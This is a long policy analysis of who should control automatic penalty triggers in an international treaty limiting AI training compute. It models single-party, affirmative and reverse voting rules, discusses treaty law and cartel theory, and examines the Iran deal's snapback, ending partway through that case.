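# Who should hold the authority to trigger automatic penalties in an AI agreement

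## What a penalty trigger is and who could hold it

An international agreement can fix its penalties in advance, so that breaking the rules brings sanctions or a loss of supplies without a new round of bargaining. The trigger is the act or event that sets off a penalty, and the penalty is automatic if it follows without a fresh decision to impose it. Researchers and campaigners have drafted agreements to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI), and any such agreement with automatic penalties must settle who should hold the trigger.

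Suppose that several states agree not to train any AI model above a certain size, and that chip exports to any state that breaks the limit will stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets such a limit at 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of calculations used in a training run. Intelligence officers in one member state notice heavy power use at an undeclared site in another and conclude that it is hosting a secret training run. If the accused state denies it, who can stop the exports?

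The reason to fix the penalty beforehand is that threats are easy to abandon when the time comes. Scholars of international relations call the general device "tying hands". In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explain that a state arranges to lose more if it later breaks a promise, but loses nothing as long as it keeps the promise. They warn that the loss has to exceed what a cheat would gain, and that with powerful AI the gain could look enormous. An automatic penalty also ties the hands of the punishers, who might otherwise find, after a violation, that cutting off a large customer is too expensive.

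### Four powers inside one trigger

Stopping the exports takes several steps, and the drafters of a treaty can hand each step to a different actor.

Somebody has to accuse a party of breaking the agreement. The legal right to do so is called standing, and drafters can give it to every party, to a few of them, or only to inspectors. Somebody has to decide whether a training run took place at the site and whether it passed the limit. Heavy power use does not settle that, because, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out, cryptocurrency mines and some factories draw the same flat, round-the-clock load as a data centre. Somebody may have the power to stop the penalty by a veto, a vote or a court ruling after the accusation and before chip shipments stop. Somebody also has to be able to end the penalty later by declaring the matter closed, so that shipments resume.

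The power to block a penalty can make all the other powers useless. If any member can accuse and inspectors confirm the run, but the accused state has a veto, chip exports to it continue. The power to end a penalty is easier to overlook when drafting, but an accused state that sees no way to regain its chip supplies has little reason to shut the run down.

### The four candidates

The simplest design lets any single party trigger the penalty. One state's written notice is then enough, and no other party has to agree about the facts. There is no vote, so protecting allies, meaning parties that would vote to shield the accused whatever the evidence, cannot block the penalty. UN Security Council Resolution 2231 of 2015, on Iran's nuclear programme, came close to this design with its "snapback", the automatic return of sanctions that had been lifted. The danger is that the state that gathers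 the evidence also judges it, and may benefit from the result. If lifting the penalty needs every party's consent, the accuser can also keep it in place.

A verification body is an international organisation that inspects, monitors and reports on compliance. It is best suited to deciding the facts, but it would also hold the power to accuse if its finding were enough to start the penalty. States have kept these steps separate in the nuclear field. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes enforcement of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as collective, in that the International Atomic Energy Agency reports and the Security Council may then impose sanctions. If the agency's report triggered the penalty, the Council's step would disappear, and a permanent member could no longer use its veto there to protect an ally. But inspectors mostly see what states let them see, and they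 answer to governments. A government that can dismiss the body's head or veto its findings can stop the penalty, even if the treaty doesn't formally give it that power.

The parties could instead vote, with the penalty applying only if a supermajority (a required share above one half, such as two thirds) supports it. Voters would then both decide the facts and have the power to block the penalty, and the vote count would not show which power they were using. A state that votes against a cut-off may doubt the evidence, or it may accept the evidence but not want to lose a trading partner. Any party can usually make an accusation, and a later vote can end the penalty. A single hostile accuser can do less harm under this arrangement, but an accused state with enough allies can more easily avoid the penalty.

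The fourth candidate is a tripwire, which starts the penalty when a measured value crosses a threshold, with no human decision in between. For AI, the value would come from monitored computing. A single reading serves as both accusation and finding, and nobody can stop the penalty unless the drafters add an override. Human judgement is exercised earlier, by the people who choose the threshold and those who build and maintain the meters. The hardware's role can vary. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) separates agreements in which devices in AI chips only verify compliance, leaving states to retaliate by other means, from agreements with an international ruleset that the hardware helps to enforce. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* includes chips that switch themselves off at a FLOP cap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*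 (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) urges caution with verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggests that several parties approve any enforcement action. That is sensible advice, but a system that follows it is no longer a tripwire, because the parties vote on the penalty and the measurements only inform their decision.

### What an agreement would measure

Compute means the chips that train and run AI models, or the amount of calculation they do. FLOP counts the total calculation in a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a cluster of chips. Scher and colleagues express a cluster's speed in H100-equivalents because chips differ. One H100-equivalent is the speed of one NVIDIA H100 chip, about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision they use. A compute threshold is an amount above which a rule applies. Their draft sets two for new training runs. The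 coalition would monitor and approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and ban larger ones. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the higher threshold.

Drafters favour triggers based on compute because the alternatives are harder to track. A dataset or an algorithm fits on a disk, while large-scale AI computing needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Baker and colleagues therefore judge compute easier to account for than data, algorithms or skilled staff, and less intrusive on unrelated work. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, similarly argues that compute is a physical asset and that controls on it are easier to verify. Compute is also easier to track because few firms supply it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and ASML makes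 all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them. This concentration also makes cutting off chip supplies a usable penalty, since only a few firms would have to stop selling.

Still, FLOP is only a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability has fallen threefold each year. A limit set to cover today's worrying models will be too high in a few years unless someone lowers it or research slows. Drafters also disagree on where to set the initial limit. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would ban large training runs, at thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. A tripwire would base penalties directly on a guess about the right threshold.

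### False penalties and blocked penalties

A trigger can fail by starting a penalty when no violation occurred (a false penalty) or by not starting one when a violation did occur (a blocked penalty). Every treaty with penalties runs both risks, but they are harder to reduce in an AI agreement.

Speed is part of the reason. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause AI development while their stock of chips keeps growing. Because of that growth, the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that secretly restarts can close the gap. In the paper's example, the country behind would need 12 months to catch a halted leader when the pause begins, but only 5.74 months two years later. These figures come from an illustrative calibration in which compute doubles every six months, so the direction matters more than the exact numbers. A procedure that was quick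 enough when the parties signed can therefore become too slow, even if its text stays the same.

The run itself may take far less time than that. A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents running at full efficiency would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. Real runs are less efficient, so a few days is more likely. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, the same site would need more than three years to reach it. The choice of threshold also determines how much time anyone has to trigger penalties before the forbidden model exists. A violator could also train slowly. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) puts the practical length of a training run at about 4.5 months at today's pace of progress, but at up to 740 days under an agreement that slowed the field, because the violator's methods and hardware would go out of date more slowly.

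Violations may also be hard to detect. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls detecting "dark compute" (facilities that a state has not declared) a critical challenge for agreements that restrict AI. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can find an unconcealed site of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 that a state is trying to hide.

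Poor visibility can lead to penalties against innocent states as easily as it can block penalties against guilty ones. To prove that it has no secret data centre, an innocent state may have to open military or intelligence facilities to inspectors. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency–security tradeoff, because the openness that shows compliance may make a state less secure. A state may therefore refuse inspectors out of guilt or ordinary caution, and outsiders will struggle to tell which. For ambiguous evidence, Baker and colleagues describe escalating responses, from requests for clarification to closer investigation to a temporary shutdown of the suspect's clusters. They also describe partial penalties, which would deter a state from committing many small, ambiguous violations that add up to a large one. An all-or-nothing trigger would not allow these intermediate responses.

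The accused is likely to be the United States or China, the two rivals that lead the field. No agreement works without both. Each would want a way to block a penalty against itself, and each is powerful enough to demand one. The council in the draft by Scher and colleagues starts with those two members and decides by consensus. Each could also gain from a false penalty on the other, since a rival without chips falls behind.

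### Affirmative and reverse votes

If the parties vote on penalties, the wording of the question matters as much as the size of the majority required. Under an affirmative vote, a penalty starts only if enough parties vote for it, while under a reverse vote it starts unless enough parties vote to stop it.

Suppose an agreement has ten parties, including the accused, and requires a two-thirds majority, which means seven votes. The accused did break the limit, but three allies protect it. If the penalty needs an affirmative vote, it can get at most six votes and fails. Under a reverse vote, the penalty takes effect unless seven parties vote to stop it. The accused and its allies have four votes and can't find three more, so the exports end.

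Suppose ten states vote, the accused is innocent, and the accuser has three loyal allies. In a reverse vote, the penalty applies unless seven states vote to stop it. The other six can all vote to stop it and still fall one short, so an innocent state loses its chips against the wishes of the majority. In an affirmative vote, the penalty needs seven votes in favor and the accuser has only four, so the penalty is not imposed. Abstaining helps the accused in an affirmative vote and the accuser in a reverse one.

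### The default when a treaty has no trigger

If an AI agreement contained no penalty clause, general international law would fill part of the gap. The main rule is Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which applies to a material breach, meaning a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty between two states, the victim of such a breach may suspend or terminate the treaty. In a treaty among more than two, the other parties may do so together, but only by unanimous agreement, so any ally of the violator could block them. A party specially affected by the breach may, on its own, suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any other innocent party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. A secret training run that broke an AI limit would arguably qualify, since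 each state holds back only because the others do.

These remedies are awkward for enforcing AI limits because they release states from the treaty. If one state broke a limit, the usual response would be for other states to stop observing it too. A state could instead suspend a promise to supply chips, if the treaty contains one.

They are also slow. Under Article 65, a state that wants to suspend must notify the others and then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If anyone objects, the parties must look for a settlement, and a party can begin formal conciliation only after 12 months without one. Gan's window is under six months, so the waiting period alone takes up half of it, and a single objection can use up the rest.

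The other default is the countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state may take to make a wrongdoer comply. Chatham House, the London policy institute, notes that lawyers generally regard this right as customary law, so it does not depend on a treaty clause. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN body that codified the rules, requires the injured state to first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. Its measures must target only the wrongdoer, be reversible as far as possible, and aim to restore compliance, not to punish. A state that acts on its own reading of the facts does so "at its peril" and breaks the law itself if that reading is wrong. The Commission also warned that countermeasures are open to abuse, especially because states are unequal in power.

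Countermeasures must also be proportionate, and states find out only afterwards whether theirs were. The United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, an official commentary with extracts from cases, describes two cases with contrasting results. When France refused to let an American airline change to a different size of aircraft in London, the United States suspended Air France's flights to Los Angeles, and a tribunal accepted this. When Hungary abandoned a joint dam project, Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube, and the International Court of Justice held that this was disproportionate. If an agreement names the penalty in advance, the accuser does not risk having its response ruled disproportionate later, and the accused knows what to expect.

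By default, a state that never promised to sell chips can stop selling them without any trigger. The International Law Commission treats such an embargo as an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation, not as a countermeasure. A trigger clause matters when the agreement itself promises supplies, or when the penalty works only if other exporters join in. In those cases the parties can write their own rule, because both the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties and the Commission's articles give precedence to a treaty's own provisions on breach.

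No AI agreement in force contains an automatic penalty, so the evidence on who should hold the trigger has to come from theory, other treaties, monitoring research and draft agreements. The monitoring research mostly doesn't address this question. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) places enforcement outside its scope, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave it to other researchers to determine what should trigger a response once inspectors have found a violation.

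## How voting rules trade false penalties against blocked ones

We can calculate how often each voting rule would go wrong by assuming that governments behave in a simple way. The example is again an agreement with ten parties, one of which is accused of breaking it. The inputs below are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often governments make unfounded charges or misjudge evidence. The resulting percentages are therefore useful for comparing rules, but not as forecasts.

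Suppose that n parties judge the same charge, that each gets it right with probability p, and that one party's mistake makes no other party's mistake more likely. A "k-of-n" rule needs at least k of the n votes. The chance that at least k parties judge correctly is

P = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j parties out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly j parties are right. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) uses this formula to prove Condorcet's jury theorem: if each voter is right more than half the time, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. A treaty vote is harder than Condorcet's case, because some voters ignore the evidence and the rule often demands more than a majority.

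### When one party is enough

If any party can start the penalty by sending a notice, every unfounded charge becomes a false penalty because nobody votes on it. If each of the nine other parties has a 2% chance of making an unfounded charge in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. Over ten years, it is about 84%.

Guilty parties can still escape punishment even when nobody has the power to block the penalty. Suppose a party breaks the limit and two of the nine others are allies protecting it, which leaves seven that might accuse it. An accuser may lose a customer or invite retaliation, so suppose each of the seven independently makes the charge only 20% of the time. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁷, or about 79%, so about one violation in five goes unpunished.

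Adding members may not fix this. Downs (1998) notes in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that each state's incentive to punish falls as membership grows. If the number of willing parties doubled to 14, but each relied more on the others and accused only 10% of the time, the chance of a charge would be about 77%, slightly lower than before.

### When the parties vote

If the penalty needs votes from seven of the ten parties, and the accused and its two allies vote against it, all seven of the others must vote in favour. If each of them independently judges correctly 90% of the time, a real violation triggers the penalty about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). With a third ally voting against, only six parties could vote in favour, so the penalty could never start.

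Barring the accused from voting and requiring six of the remaining nine votes barely changes the required share (67% instead of 70%), but one of the seven unaligned parties can now make a mistake without blocking the penalty. The penalty therefore follows a real violation much more often, about 85% of the time. That falls to 53% if the accused has three allies instead of two, and four allies can block the penalty entirely.

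If the vote is reversed, seven of the ten parties must vote to stop the penalty. The accused and its two allies supply three votes, so a guilty state escapes the penalty only if at least four of the seven unaligned parties misjudge the evidence, which happens about 0.3% of the time. If the accused is innocent and the accuser has no allies, the accused needs votes from six of the eight other parties and gets them about 96% of the time. If the accuser has two allies, all six unaligned parties must judge correctly, and the chance of stopping the penalty falls to 53%.

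| Rule | Penalty after a real violation, two protecting allies | Same, three protecting allies | Penalty after an unfounded charge, lone accuser | Same, accuser has two allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any single party | 79% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Seven of ten must vote for it | 48% | 0% | 0.002% | 0.1% |
| Six of nine must vote for it (accused barred) | 85% | 53% | 0.04% | 1.6% |
| Seven of ten must vote to stop it | 99.7% | 98% | 4% | 47% |

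The first row accounts for the chance that no one makes the charge, while the voting rows assume that a vote is already under way. If parties are as reluctant to call a vote as they are to make an accusation, the voting rows' figures for real violations should be about a fifth lower.

### What reversing the vote changes

If every party votes, a reverse vote is an affirmative vote with a lower threshold. When stopping a penalty takes seven of ten votes, any four states can impose it by refusing to stop it. Four states can therefore punish an innocent party under the reverse rule, whereas four can protect a guilty party under an affirmative rule that requires seven votes to impose a penalty.

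The general case for reversing the vote therefore depends on which bloc is more likely to form. An accused state has a strong motive to collect protectors, who only have to vote no. An accuser needs partners who will help punish a state they believe or suspect is innocent, and who will share the burden of doing so. If such partners are harder to find than protectors, a reverse vote prevents more errors than it causes. The argument is weaker in an agreement between two rival camps, where both the accuser and the accused have loyal allies.

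Suppose that one in five of the parties convinced by the evidence still won't vote against a trading partner. In the model, each unaligned party then votes for the penalty only 72% of the time, and the seven-of-ten affirmative rule punishes a real violation about 10% of the time, down from 48%. Under the six-of-nine rule, the punishment rate drops from 85% to 37%. Under the reverse rule, the rate stays at 99.7% if the hesitant parties abstain and is still about 90% if they all vote to stop the penalty.

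If a reverse vote must be unanimous to stop a penalty, it becomes a single-party trigger, because the accuser can ensure the penalty goes ahead by voting against stopping it. The World Trade Organization has a rule of this kind, though a panel must rule on the dispute first.

The choice between the rules also depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose that a charge is as likely to be true as false and that a guilty state would have two allies protecting it. If the accuser has no allies, the reverse vote does less expected harm than the seven-of-ten affirmative vote unless a false penalty is at least about 14 times as harmful as a blocked one. If the accuser has two allies, that threshold falls to about 1.1 times.

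The reverse vote looks weaker when compared with the six-of-nine rule. It then prevents about four blocked penalties for each false one it adds if the accuser is alone, but only about one for every three if the accuser has two allies. In the second case, the reverse vote comes out ahead only if a false penalty is less than about a third as harmful as a blocked one. Barring the accused from voting prevents most blocked penalties and adds few false ones. Reversing the vote prevents nearly all the rest, but it adds many more false penalties if accusers have allies.

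*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) proves that, for any committee, the voting threshold that minimises expected loss never falls as false approvals cause greater losses or as bad proposals make up a larger share of those put to a vote. If the parties to a treaty expect a larger share of charges to be unfounded, a penalty should therefore need at least as many votes, and possibly more.

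### When voters share a source

The model so far assumes that the parties make their mistakes independently. But few governments can monitor a foreign data centre on their own, and many would judge a charge from the same intelligence file, perhaps supplied by the accuser. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) lists shared sources of information, deliberation and strategic voting as reasons why votes are correlated, and notes that adding voters then helps little.

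Li and Hai model this by splitting each voter's judgement into a shared part and a private part. The correlation ρ measures the weight of the shared part. As ρ approaches 1, the result of every k-of-n rule approaches that of asking one voter.

In the ten-party model, if the unaligned parties all rely on one source that is right 90% of the time, they vote as a bloc. With two protecting allies, the seven-of-ten affirmative rule then punishes 90% of real violations, up from 48%, because seven separate judgements have become one. But it also turns 10% of unfounded charges by a lone accuser into penalties, where before it stopped nearly all of them. The reverse rule produces the same two rates. The threshold then matters only where a bloc is large enough to decide the vote alone.

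Even a partly shared source limits how much voting can reduce errors. By Li and Hai's formula, if each voter is right 90% of the time and the correlation ρ is 0.5, a majority vote among infinitely many voters is still wrong about 3.5% of the time. They measured correlations among 28 language models that judged test questions. Models from different families had an average correlation of nearly 0.6, and repeated answers from the same model had a typical correlation of about 1. Nobody has comparable figures for states, but allies that share one intelligence feed may be closer to repeated answers from one model. If so, a second, independent source of evidence would reduce errors more than extra votes would.

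### When votes are strategic

A voter who cares only about the truth may still vote against their own reading of the evidence. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) study juries that must be unanimous to convict. One juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who recognizes this treats those votes as evidence of guilt, and may vote to convict despite private doubts. The paper shows that unanimity can produce high rates of both false convictions and false acquittals, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

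Under the seven-of-ten rule, if the accused has two protecting allies, the seven other parties must agree unanimously, so each of them is in the position of that juror. A doubtful government may vote for the penalty because it assumes the other six know something it doesn't. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* responds by adding mistrials and communication between jurors to the model. Treaty parties also talk before they vote and can vote again, so the problem is probably smaller for them if they share their evidence honestly.

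Governments must also want to carry out the penalty. Gan works out when a country would benefit from answering a secret breach by restarting its own AI development. The strategic position it would recover, weighted by the chance of surviving the race, must be worth more than the added development cost and danger. In the paper's main example, the weighted position is worth 1.2 and the added cost and danger total 0.8, so the threat is credible.

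The result reverses in the more dangerous race from the underlying scenario, where a catastrophe is 80% likely. Gan finds that the leader would then rather keep waiting than respond, and that the leader's threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research during the pause. An automatic penalty cannot fully remove this choice, because a party that finds the penalty ruinous can leave the agreement or quietly keep trading.

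### How large the penalty must be

A state deciding whether to cheat compares the chance of a penalty if it cheats, q, with the chance if it complies, f. If a penalty would mean a loss of L and cheating would bring a gain of G, deterrence requires (q − f) × L ≥ G. False penalties therefore weaken deterrence as well as harming innocent states, because a state that may lose its chip supplies anyway has less to lose by cheating.

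Suppose a violator has a 79% chance of being charged under every rule, unfounded charges occur at the rate given above, and accusers act alone. To deter a violation, the penalty must then be at least 1.3 times the violator's gain under the reverse vote, 1.5 times under the six-of-nine rule, 1.6 times under the single-party trigger and 2.6 times under the seven-of-ten affirmative rule. The single-party trigger catches slightly more violators than the reverse vote but needs a larger penalty because it punishes so many innocent parties.

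Deterrence may not require a high chance of punishment. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of timely detection makes complying as attractive as cheating. After allowing for the chance that nobody makes a charge, the seven-of-ten rule punishes about 38% of violations, which is just enough. That figure assumes somebody notices every violation. If monitoring finds only half of them, the seven-of-ten rule punishes 19%, compared with 34% under the six-of-nine rule and 39% under the reverse vote.

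These figures may be optimistic because Gan assumes that every finding is truthful, which rules out false alarms. At the 32% threshold, a state that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. That might be acceptable in a tariff dispute, but it is poor protection if one success could decide the race.

Voting also takes time. With no delay between a finding and the response, the pause in Gan's main example remains worth keeping until month 18.9. With a one-month delay, it is worth keeping only until month 14.8, and with a two-month delay, until month 10.9. Each month of deliberation shortens the workable agreement by about four months. The dates are illustrative, but delay is a problem for any rule that requires a meeting between the evidence and the penalty.

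### Why some false penalties are the price of deterrence

Economists worked out the basic theory of punishment under unreliable evidence by studying cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1982) examines how firms that have secretly agreed to restrict output can police one another. Each firm sees the market price but not its rivals' output. A low price may mean that someone is cheating, or only that demand is weak.

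In their solution, the firms cooperate until the price falls below an agreed trigger. They then start a price war, in which they all raise output for a fixed period, before returning to cooperation. The price war hurts them all. If its length and the trigger are well chosen, no firm gains by cheating, so every price war follows weak demand and is a false penalty. The firms can work this out, but they must still go through with the price wars, because otherwise cheating would be profitable.

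If an innocent state can produce any reading that a guilty one can, the parties to a treaty can rule out false penalties only by never punishing anyone, which would leave no deterrence. They can still choose how often false penalties occur.

Later work compares mild, frequent penalties of this kind with harsh, rare ones. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) shows that the best symmetric arrangement in this model can use only two output levels, with the last observed price determining which comes next. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), David Pearce explains why milder punishment over a wider range of prices generally does worse. The wider range includes more prices that honest behaviour often produces, so it separates good conduct from bad less well.

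Downs reaches a similar conclusion about treaties. When states cannot be sure that a violation occurred, answering each apparent breach in kind will sometimes punish an innocent state. That state may retaliate, and the two can end up in a cycle of retaliation. Downs prefers to make the penalty larger rather than smaller and to require more evidence before it starts, with the required evidence rising as the information gets worse. This has a political drawback, because leaders who wait for better evidence look as if they are ignoring violations and may therefore retaliate too early.

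This conflicts less than it seems to with the advice of Baker and colleagues to escalate gradually. In the cartel model, firms observe the price automatically and cannot investigate further, so a mild response only punishes mildly. An inspection or a temporary shutdown also produces evidence, which lets the parties reserve the full penalty for clearer cases. The theory gives less support to small sanctions that produce no evidence.

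A long agreement has a further problem, because it judges the same states again and again. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, study players who test one another's behaviour statistically and punish permanently once a test fails. They offer two designs:

- Continuous testing keeps the chance of ever punishing an innocent player below a chosen limit, however long the game lasts. It works only against a cheat whose behaviour stays the same over time.
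- Testing in separate batches deals with a cheat who changes tactics, but it gives no overall limit on false punishments.

An AI agreement would benefit from both guarantees, because a state could train in short bursts at irregular times, and because one false alarm would end the agreement if punishment were permanent. The proofs also assume that all players see the same record of moves, which would not be true if a state hid a data centre.

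### Deeper agreements need harsher penalties

Agreements that ask more of their members need stronger penalties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, show this with two states that would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. As the treaty cuts tariffs further, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. A 5% cut needs a punishment of only two periods, but even a permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37%.

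The cheat must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating. The harm to the victim does not matter, and the three point out that fairness has to come second. This is hard to reconcile with the legal requirement that countermeasures be proportionate. A ban on training powerful models would ask far more of its members than a 5% tariff cut, so it would need a very large penalty, and each false penalty would do more harm.

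Some scholars, whom Downs calls the managerial school, doubt that penalties matter much. The best known, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argue that states mostly break treaties because of ambiguous wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances. They think states would do better to clarify the rules and help one another comply. On this view, an automatic penalty would mostly hit states that never meant to cheat.

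Downs and colleagues reply that compliance is high because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. They compare these states to school orchestras that make few mistakes because they play easy pieces. Downs later reported a correlation of 0.74 between how much 50 environmental agreements changed behaviour and how strong their enforcement provisions were. He called the measure of changed behaviour crude, and the correlation does not show that the penalties caused the change. The managerial point still matters for the trigger, because a rule that does not distinguish a late declaration from a secret training run will impose the same penalty on both.

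### Breaches that a treaty tolerates

In several models, a good agreement allows for governments sometimes breaking a rule because of pressure at home that they did not foresee. Downs and Rocke's *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995) makes this argument about trade. Leaders usually gain from open markets, but they know that in a bad recession an industry may demand protection that is too politically damaging to refuse. They can't specify those conditions in advance, and they fear that rivals would abuse a clause that allowed breaches on demand. They therefore agree on penalties high enough to discourage routine cheating but low enough to accept in an emergency. By this account, the weak penalties in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) were deliberate.

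*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models a treaty with an escape clause, which lets a government legally suspend its obligations by paying a cost, k. In each period a government learns how much it would gain by breaking the rules. If the gain is smaller than k, it complies. If the gain is larger, and k is not too high, it uses the clause and returns to compliance in the next period. The others do not retaliate, since they may need the clause themselves. If k is too high, a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement, and if k is too low, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little.

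In this design, the violator triggers its own penalty by admitting the breach and paying where the other states can see. The international body only has to confirm the payment, so there is no need for a vote, a contested finding or an accusation. Other states punish only a government that breaks the rules without paying.

Rosendorff (2005), in *Stability and Rigidity*, finds that tolerating suspensions reduces cooperation in each period but makes a complete breakdown less likely. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, examine the case in which only the government knows how much political pressure it faces, so an escape clause it can use without giving anything up invites abuse.

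These arguments suit trade better than AI development, because a government can later reverse a tariff increase. A state that suspends its obligations for a few months and trains a forbidden model keeps the model when it returns to compliance. Rosendorff and Milner observe that some arms control agreements, such as those from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), have no escape clause. In an AI agreement, a penalty that the violator accepts voluntarily could make sense for breaches that can be undone, such as a late declaration of chips or a postponed inspection. For a training run above the limit, the parties would need a trigger that works without the violator's cooperation.

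## What happened when one state could start the penalty

The Iran nuclear deal gave individual states the power to trigger a penalty. In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). On 20 July the UN Security Council, whose decisions bind all UN members, unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and agreed to lift the sanctions it had imposed on Iran since 2006. The resolution also included a procedure for restoring those sanctions, known as the snapback. The United States tried to use it in 2020, and France, Germany and the United Kingdom used it in 2025.

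### How Resolution 2231 reversed the veto

The Council normally needs nine of its 15 votes to adopt a resolution, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, explains in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* (2025) that the negotiators worried a single permanent member could veto new sanctions if Iran cheated. They therefore had the Council vote on whether to keep sanctions lifted.

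The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reproduces the procedure for restoring sanctions. A state in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The Council then has 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must do so. Unless the Council adopts such a resolution, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day, without a vote to restore them.

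After a complaint, the sanctions on Iran return unless the Security Council adopts a resolution to continue relief. A permanent member that makes a complaint can therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution. Russia and China can vote for relief, but they can't use their vetoes to protect Iran, because a veto can only defeat a resolution. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme*, report that some diplomats call this "reversing the power of the veto". The resolution also fails if too few members vote for it, so seven members can restore the sanctions by abstaining. This matters most for Germany, which could make a complaint but has no veto.

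The accusing state also judges the facts, because the sanctions can return without any finding from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors who report on Iran. Iran can ask for an opinion from an advisory board with one member chosen by each side and a third who is independent, but the Council promised only to "take into account" that opinion and the views of the states involved. The accusing state can also call off the penalty by telling the Council within the 30 days that the issue has been resolved.

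Before going to the Council, a complaining state was supposed to use the deal's own dispute procedure. This could take up to 35 days, according to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work. The procedure started in the Joint Commission, a committee of the deal's participants. Five of the Commission's eight members could settle a dispute over inspectors' access, but no majority could dismiss a complaint. A state unsatisfied with the outcome could go on to the Council. The procedure and the Council stage together could take up to 65 days. In Gan's main example, a delay of about that length would shorten a workable AI pause by eight months.

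Once the sanctions are back, lifting them takes a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto. A permanent member that starts the penalty can therefore keep it in place for as long as it likes. Before the 2025 snapback, Dmitry Polyanskiy, then Russia's acting representative at the UN, warned in *Letter dated 11 August 2025* (Polyanskiy, 2025) that the sanctions would last indefinitely because Resolution 2231 had no provision for lifting them a second time.

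The penalty was also all or nothing, because the six resolutions would return together. Iran had announced in 2015 that it would treat even a partial return as grounds to stop meeting its commitments, so the trigger could punish a violation only by putting the whole agreement at risk. The drafters did protect companies that had signed contracts with Iran in good faith, by ruling out retroactive effects. They also wrote that the deal set no precedent for other states.

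### An accuser that had left the deal

The United States left the JCPOA on 8 May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. From July 2019, IAEA inspectors verified that Iran was exceeding some of the deal's limits. In August 2020 the Council rejected an American proposal to extend an expiring arms embargo on Iran. On 20 August, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance, a step that Davenport says was meant to save the embargo.

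Other governments mostly accepted that Iran had exceeded the limits, but they disputed whether the United States could still use the trigger, which was reserved for a "JCPOA participant State". The next day, Kelly Craft, the American ambassador to the UN, defended her country's right to use it in *Letter dated 21 August 2020* (Craft 2020). She pointed out that the resolution lists the participants by name, including the United States, and does not require them to still be taking part. The drafters had added the word "State" to keep the European Union from using the trigger, so they knew how to narrow the list. She also argued that the JCPOA was a non-binding political arrangement, so leaving it broke no law and took away none of the United States' rights under the resolution.

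Twenty-two international lawyers answered her in Völkerrechtsblog's *Note on The United States' Claim to Activate the Snapback Mechanism* (2020). They argued that states became participants by joining the deal, and that the Council had only attached certain rights to that status. The American president had announced in 2018 that he was ending US participation. The lawyers also cited the International Court of Justice, which held in 1971 that a party that disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights that come with them.

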